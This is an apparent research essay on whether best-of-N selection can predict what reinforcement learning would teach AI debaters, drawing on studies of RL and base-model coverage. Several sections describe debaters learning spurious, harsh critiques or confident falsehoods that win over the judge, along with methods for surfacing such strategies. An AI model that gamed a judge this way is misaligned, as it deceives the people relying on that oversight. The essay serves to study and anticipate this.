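Part of the gain from reinforcement learning can come from a trivial habit. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base by reinforcement learning and compared it with the untrained model. The trained model consistently began its solutions with "Alright, I have this problem". When the researchers forced the untrained model to begin with "Alright" on 120 competition mathematics problems, its accuracy rose from 10.0% to 13.2%. That is 35% of the gain from training, which raised accuracy to 19.3%.

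Selecting correct answers one problem at a time would hardly have revealed the effect of "Alright", because at those accuracies the word would be only about 1.3 times as common among correct answers as among all answers.

### Plans whose first move scores badly

Selecting one turn at a time can miss a plan even when each of its moves is fairly common. In training, for example, a critic first agreed with the proposer and then reversed itself in the last turn. Suppose one first-turn draft in ten agrees, and one final-turn draft in ten then reverses. If agreeing always gets the worst immediate score, best-of-16 keeps an agreeing draft only when all sixteen drafts agree, which has a probability of 10^−16. A larger N makes this even less likely.

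Selecting among complete debates avoids this problem. The whole plan appears in 1 in 100 sampled debates, so Bo16 over complete debates could use it up to 15% of the time. A nested tree can also find such a plan because it scores each move by what follows. But both methods can find only plans that the debate format allows. Arcadia Alignment gave its critics only one turn and forbade them to concede, so neither a larger pool nor stronger selection could have revealed the last-turn reversal.

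### Skills and opponents that change during training

Some strategies are rare because they require several steps, each of which the model often gets wrong. To refute a program with a counterexample, a critic has to choose an input on which the program fails, work out the correct output, trace the program's actual output, and explain the mismatch. If the critic succeeds at each step 20% of the time, independently of the others, it completes all four in one attempt out of 625. Raising each rate to 40% makes the refutation 16 times as common, and raising each to 60% makes it 81 times as common.

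Sampling with a larger N can turn up the occasional complete refutation, but selection doesn't change the model's success rate at each step. Training can improve the steps separately if some questions reward a partial refutation. Otherwise, it needs complete refutations to reinforce. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) trained small models on synthetic tasks that combine several basic skills. Models that had mastered each skill could still fail to improve under reinforcement learning if they never produced a complete solution. A modest amount of supervised practice at combining the skills made large gains possible.

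An opponent that is also learning creates a different problem, because a strategy may have no value until the opponent changes. Suppose the critic learns to call every solution incomplete. The proposer can then gain by listing each step and explaining why nothing is missing. Against the original critic, the same list may only waste words. In that case the judge won't score it higher, and best-of-N won't favor it at any N.

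Using best-of-N selection for both debaters shows how each could respond to arguments the other already writes. It does not show a long series of responses to strategies neither debater uses yet, and it cannot show debaters forgetting defenses they no longer need, the failure Irving and colleagues warned about.

### Does reinforcement learning go beyond the base model?

If training only makes arguments the base model already produces more common, enough samples from the base model should contain anything a trained debater would write. Researchers have argued about whether training is limited in this way mainly in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. They often use pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

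The best-known case for this view is *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models solved more problems when each model had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised accuracy with one attempt from 26.1% to 42.5%, but lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256).

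Yue and colleagues found at least one attempt with correct reasoning for 24 of the 25 hardest grade-school problems that the base model solved, so lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. They also found that the base model gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, although this analysis covered only two problems.

The second analysis could also miss small but important changes, because it averages the log-probability over all the tokens in a solution. Zhang and colleagues let the untrained model write most of each solution, but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models disagreed about the most likely next one. Replacing only about 4% of tokens in this way recovered 90.5% of the gain in accuracy. In a 150-token argument, six tokens with a base probability of 1% each would make the whole argument about a trillion times less likely than if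 those tokens were certain, but would lower the average log-probability by only 0.18 nats per token. A researcher should therefore look at the largest differences as well as the average.

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried to match the results of training without changing the weights or using a reward. Their method, power sampling, favors responses that are already likely under the base model, weighting each response by its probability raised to the fourth power. The sampler repeatedly picks a random point in a response, rewrites everything after it, and accepts or rejects the new version according to its likelihood. This used nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

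On a set of 500 mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.6% with ordinary sampling, 74.8% with power sampling and 78.5% after training with GRPO. On a programming benchmark, power sampling did better than training, by 57.3% to 53.7%. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) reproduced the main result with a method that took 0.36 minutes per problem instead of 4.1.

Karan and Du reached 69.0% on the mathematics set just by lowering the sampling temperature, which gave two-thirds of the gain from training. Power sampling added only 5.8 points to that. Zhang and colleagues found a similarly small benefit with Qwen3-4B-Base on the same benchmark, where power sampling added 2.4 points to low-temperature sampling and stayed about 11 points below the trained model. On the harder competition problems, it gave no consistent gain. More of its responses hit the length limit or became repetitive, so the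 limit may explain part of the failure.

The opposing evidence comes from tasks that the base model almost never solves. ProRL, a 2025 paper on prolonged reinforcement learning, reported that long training let the model solve some problems that extensive sampling from the base model had not solved, according to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026). These gains appeared on puzzles with letters arranged in two dimensions, according to *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025). That paper also describes a staged training method that reached a 100% pass rate on a family of synthetic problems designed to require new strategies.

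*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared two methods on the same base models. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points, while a method that also taught the model a few worked solutions to problems at the edge of its ability raised it by 9.8 points. Because a teacher model supplied those solutions, the gain is weaker evidence that reinforcement learning alone can expand what a model solves. Yue and colleagues had already found that learning from a stronger model could do so.

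The size of the training budget explains much of the disagreement. In the puzzle experiments, none of 90 runs learned the switch when it appeared in 1 in 232 pre-training decisions or fewer. When Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues gave the 1-in-232 case four to eight times the budget, 15 of 20 runs learned it. Qu points out that no finite sample can distinguish a solution with zero probability from one with a very small probability. Finding no example in 256 samples therefore puts an upper limit on coverage, but doesn't show that training can't reach the strategy.

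Even the results of Yue and colleagues give limited support to Bo16 as a stand-in for RL. Their base models needed tens or hundreds of attempts to catch up with the RL-trained models, and pass@k assumes a checker that recognizes every success. If training a debater works the same way, choosing among sixteen drafts with a fallible judge can still miss most of what the debater learns.

### From mathematics to persuasion

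The claim that training stays within the base model's abilities is less reassuring for debate than for mathematics. A base model may be unable to prove a difficult theorem, but it can already write a confident falsehood or an unfair criticism. The harsh, spurious critiques that emerged in training used ordinary English, and training only had to make them common to mislead the judge.

Debate also differs in its reward. GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts when a program marks them all wrong, as Cai and colleagues explain. A debate judge that gives each losing argument a slightly different score still provides a signal. Training may therefore move gradually towards a persuasive strategy that the base model almost never uses in its final form. But a noisy judge may reward random differences, so training on its scores does not always reach further than training on correct answers.

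There is less evidence about strategies that unfold over several turns. Yue and colleagues mention the lack of multi-turn interaction as one possible reason their models found no new kinds of reasoning. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) reports that, in models that carry out computer tasks over many turns, reinforcement learning largely kept basic skills but changed how the models combined them. This setting is closer to debate, though a computer terminal does not learn to counter the model's strategy.

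The mathematics results are most useful for estimating how the number of attempts limits learning, but they don't give an upper bound on what a trained debater could do to a judge.

### Testing a suspected strategy

A researcher who can only sample from a debater can describe a strategy in its prompt to test whether the judge would reward it. Ideas for strategies to test can come from transcripts of a smaller debater that the researcher has trained, from people who have tried to fool the judge, or from a model asked to list the judge's likely weaknesses.

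The test needs a control prompt of similar length that asks for a harmless change of style. Both versions should argue the same questions against the same opponent, with a limit on argument length. With 400 debates per version, the standard error of each win rate is about 2.5 percentage points. The researcher should also measure accuracy, since a strategy that wins more often by explaining the evidence better is not a problem.

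A high win rate shows that the judge would reward the strategy if the debater used it. To estimate whether training would find it, the researcher also needs its coverage under the ordinary prompt. Another model can label a large set of drafts, and a person can check some of the labels. If the strategy appears in none of n drafts, its coverage is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Ruling out coverage of 1 in 1,500, which gave even odds in the earlier example, takes about 4,500 drafts, or 50 drafts on each of 90 questions. With many drafts per question, the researcher should also check the questions separately, because a strategy that is rare overall may be common on a few.

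Sampling settings can hide rare strategies. If a strategy depends on a word with a probability of 1%, and the only alternative has 99%, a temperature of 0.8 cuts the word's probability to about 0.3%, and a temperature of 0.6 cuts it to 0.05%. Many experiments also use top-p sampling, which discards the least likely words at each step. At a top-p of 0.95, this word would never appear. Coverage estimates should therefore use the same settings as the training run.

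The researcher can test the effect of a learning opponent in the same way, by putting a suspected strategy into the opponent's prompt and running best-of-N again for the other side. If selection now favors arguments it previously rejected, the opponent's learning is likely to matter. Repeating this a few times gives a rough picture of how the two sides might adapt.

These tests cover only strategies that someone has thought of. A failed test is also ambiguous, because the model may have refused to use the strategy or used it clumsily. Thousands of training updates might make a debater much better at using it.

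### Selecting habits and plans

A researcher can look for unsuspected habits by selecting one prompt for the whole set of questions instead of one argument for each question. For example, a model writes 64 different instructions, and the researcher keeps the one with the highest average win rate. Small advantages then add up across questions, as they do in training. Prompt evolution repeats this process, but a single round is enough to show whether any shared instruction helps.

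The winning prompt needs a second test on new questions. If each of 64 equally good prompts argues 100 debates, the best one will score about 12 percentage points above average by luck alone. The researcher can also collect the first sentences of winning arguments and require the debater to start every argument with one of them.

This method can miss habits that no simple instruction describes. In the "Alright" experiment, the trained model's later word choices contributed more than the opening did. Zhang and colleagues tried and failed to reproduce that benefit with fixed rules for inserting reflective words such as "Wait".

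Finding plans requires a score for the complete debate. For a critic with two turns, the procedure could run as follows:

1. Draw 50 opening critiques of one solution, and record the judge's immediate score for each.
2. Draw ten rebuttals to each critique.
3. Draw ten final replies from the critic to each rebuttal, and have the judge score the complete debates.
4. Keep the final reply that scores best for the critic after each rebuttal, then average over the ten rebuttals.
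5. Look for opening critiques with a poor immediate score but a good final average, and test them again with new rebuttals and replies.

Averaging over the rebuttals prevents an opening from looking good just because the proposer gave one weak reply. This takes 5,550 calls to the debater model for each solution, so it may be practical for only a few questions. Sampling complete debates and keeping the ones the critic wins takes fewer calls, but many of those wins will come from poor play by the proposer. Both methods miss a plan if the base policy almost never carries out the plan's second half.

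### Extrapolating from the highest scores

Rare behavior can sometimes be predicted from the largest values in a sample too small to contain it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) predicts how often a model will misbehave when it receives many more queries than an evaluation contains. It measures the probability of the behavior for each query and extrapolates from the highest probabilities. This method predicted the frequency of behavior that had not appeared in the evaluation. A log-normal curve greatly underestimated this frequency because it put too little probability in the extreme tail.

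A debate researcher could apply the same reasoning to a judge's scores by drawing 1,000 arguments for each question and plotting the average best score among N arguments, in log-odds, against N. If the highest scores follow an exponential tail, every tenfold increase in N raises the average best score by about the same amount. The researcher should extrapolate beyond N = 1,000 only if a trend fitted up to N = 100 predicts the result at N = 1,000.

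This adaptation assumes that arguments at larger N resemble the best ones already in the sample. A strategy that appears in an average of 1 in 10,000 drafts has a 90% chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000. If it is absent, the curve describes only ordinary arguments. The forecast also gives a score without the argument that would earn it, so a researcher can learn that the judge may become overconfident at large N, but not which weakness the debater would exploit.

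### Training on the selected arguments

Some developers let customers fine-tune a model without giving them its weights. The researcher can fine-tune the debater on its own best-of-N output in several rounds, each using drafts from the latest model. If the model imitated each set of winners perfectly, three rounds of Bo16 would have the same effect as selecting once from 4,096 (16 × 16 × 16) drafts. A strategy that always wins could grow from 0.01% of arguments to 0.16%, then 2.5%, then 34%, with only 48 drafts per question.

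This only works if the strategy appears in the early rounds. With 1,000 questions, the first round produces 16,000 drafts and an average of 1.6 uses of the strategy. The strategy has about a 20% chance of not appearing at all, and one or two examples among 1,000 may have little effect on the model. More questions are therefore especially valuable in the first round.

Repeated fine-tuning can strengthen habits across questions, and it can also strengthen plans if the researcher selects complete debates. Fine-tuning the opponent between rounds lets the opponent adapt to some extent. After each round, the researcher should test the model without selection, on new questions and with a held-out judge.

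The process still differs from reinforcement learning because imitating winners does not directly teach the model to avoid arguments that lose, and the opponent changes only a few times instead of after every update. A harmful habit that appears after three rounds is likely to appear in full training too. If none appears, a long run might still produce one, because it takes hundreds of small steps and the researcher has tested only three large ones.
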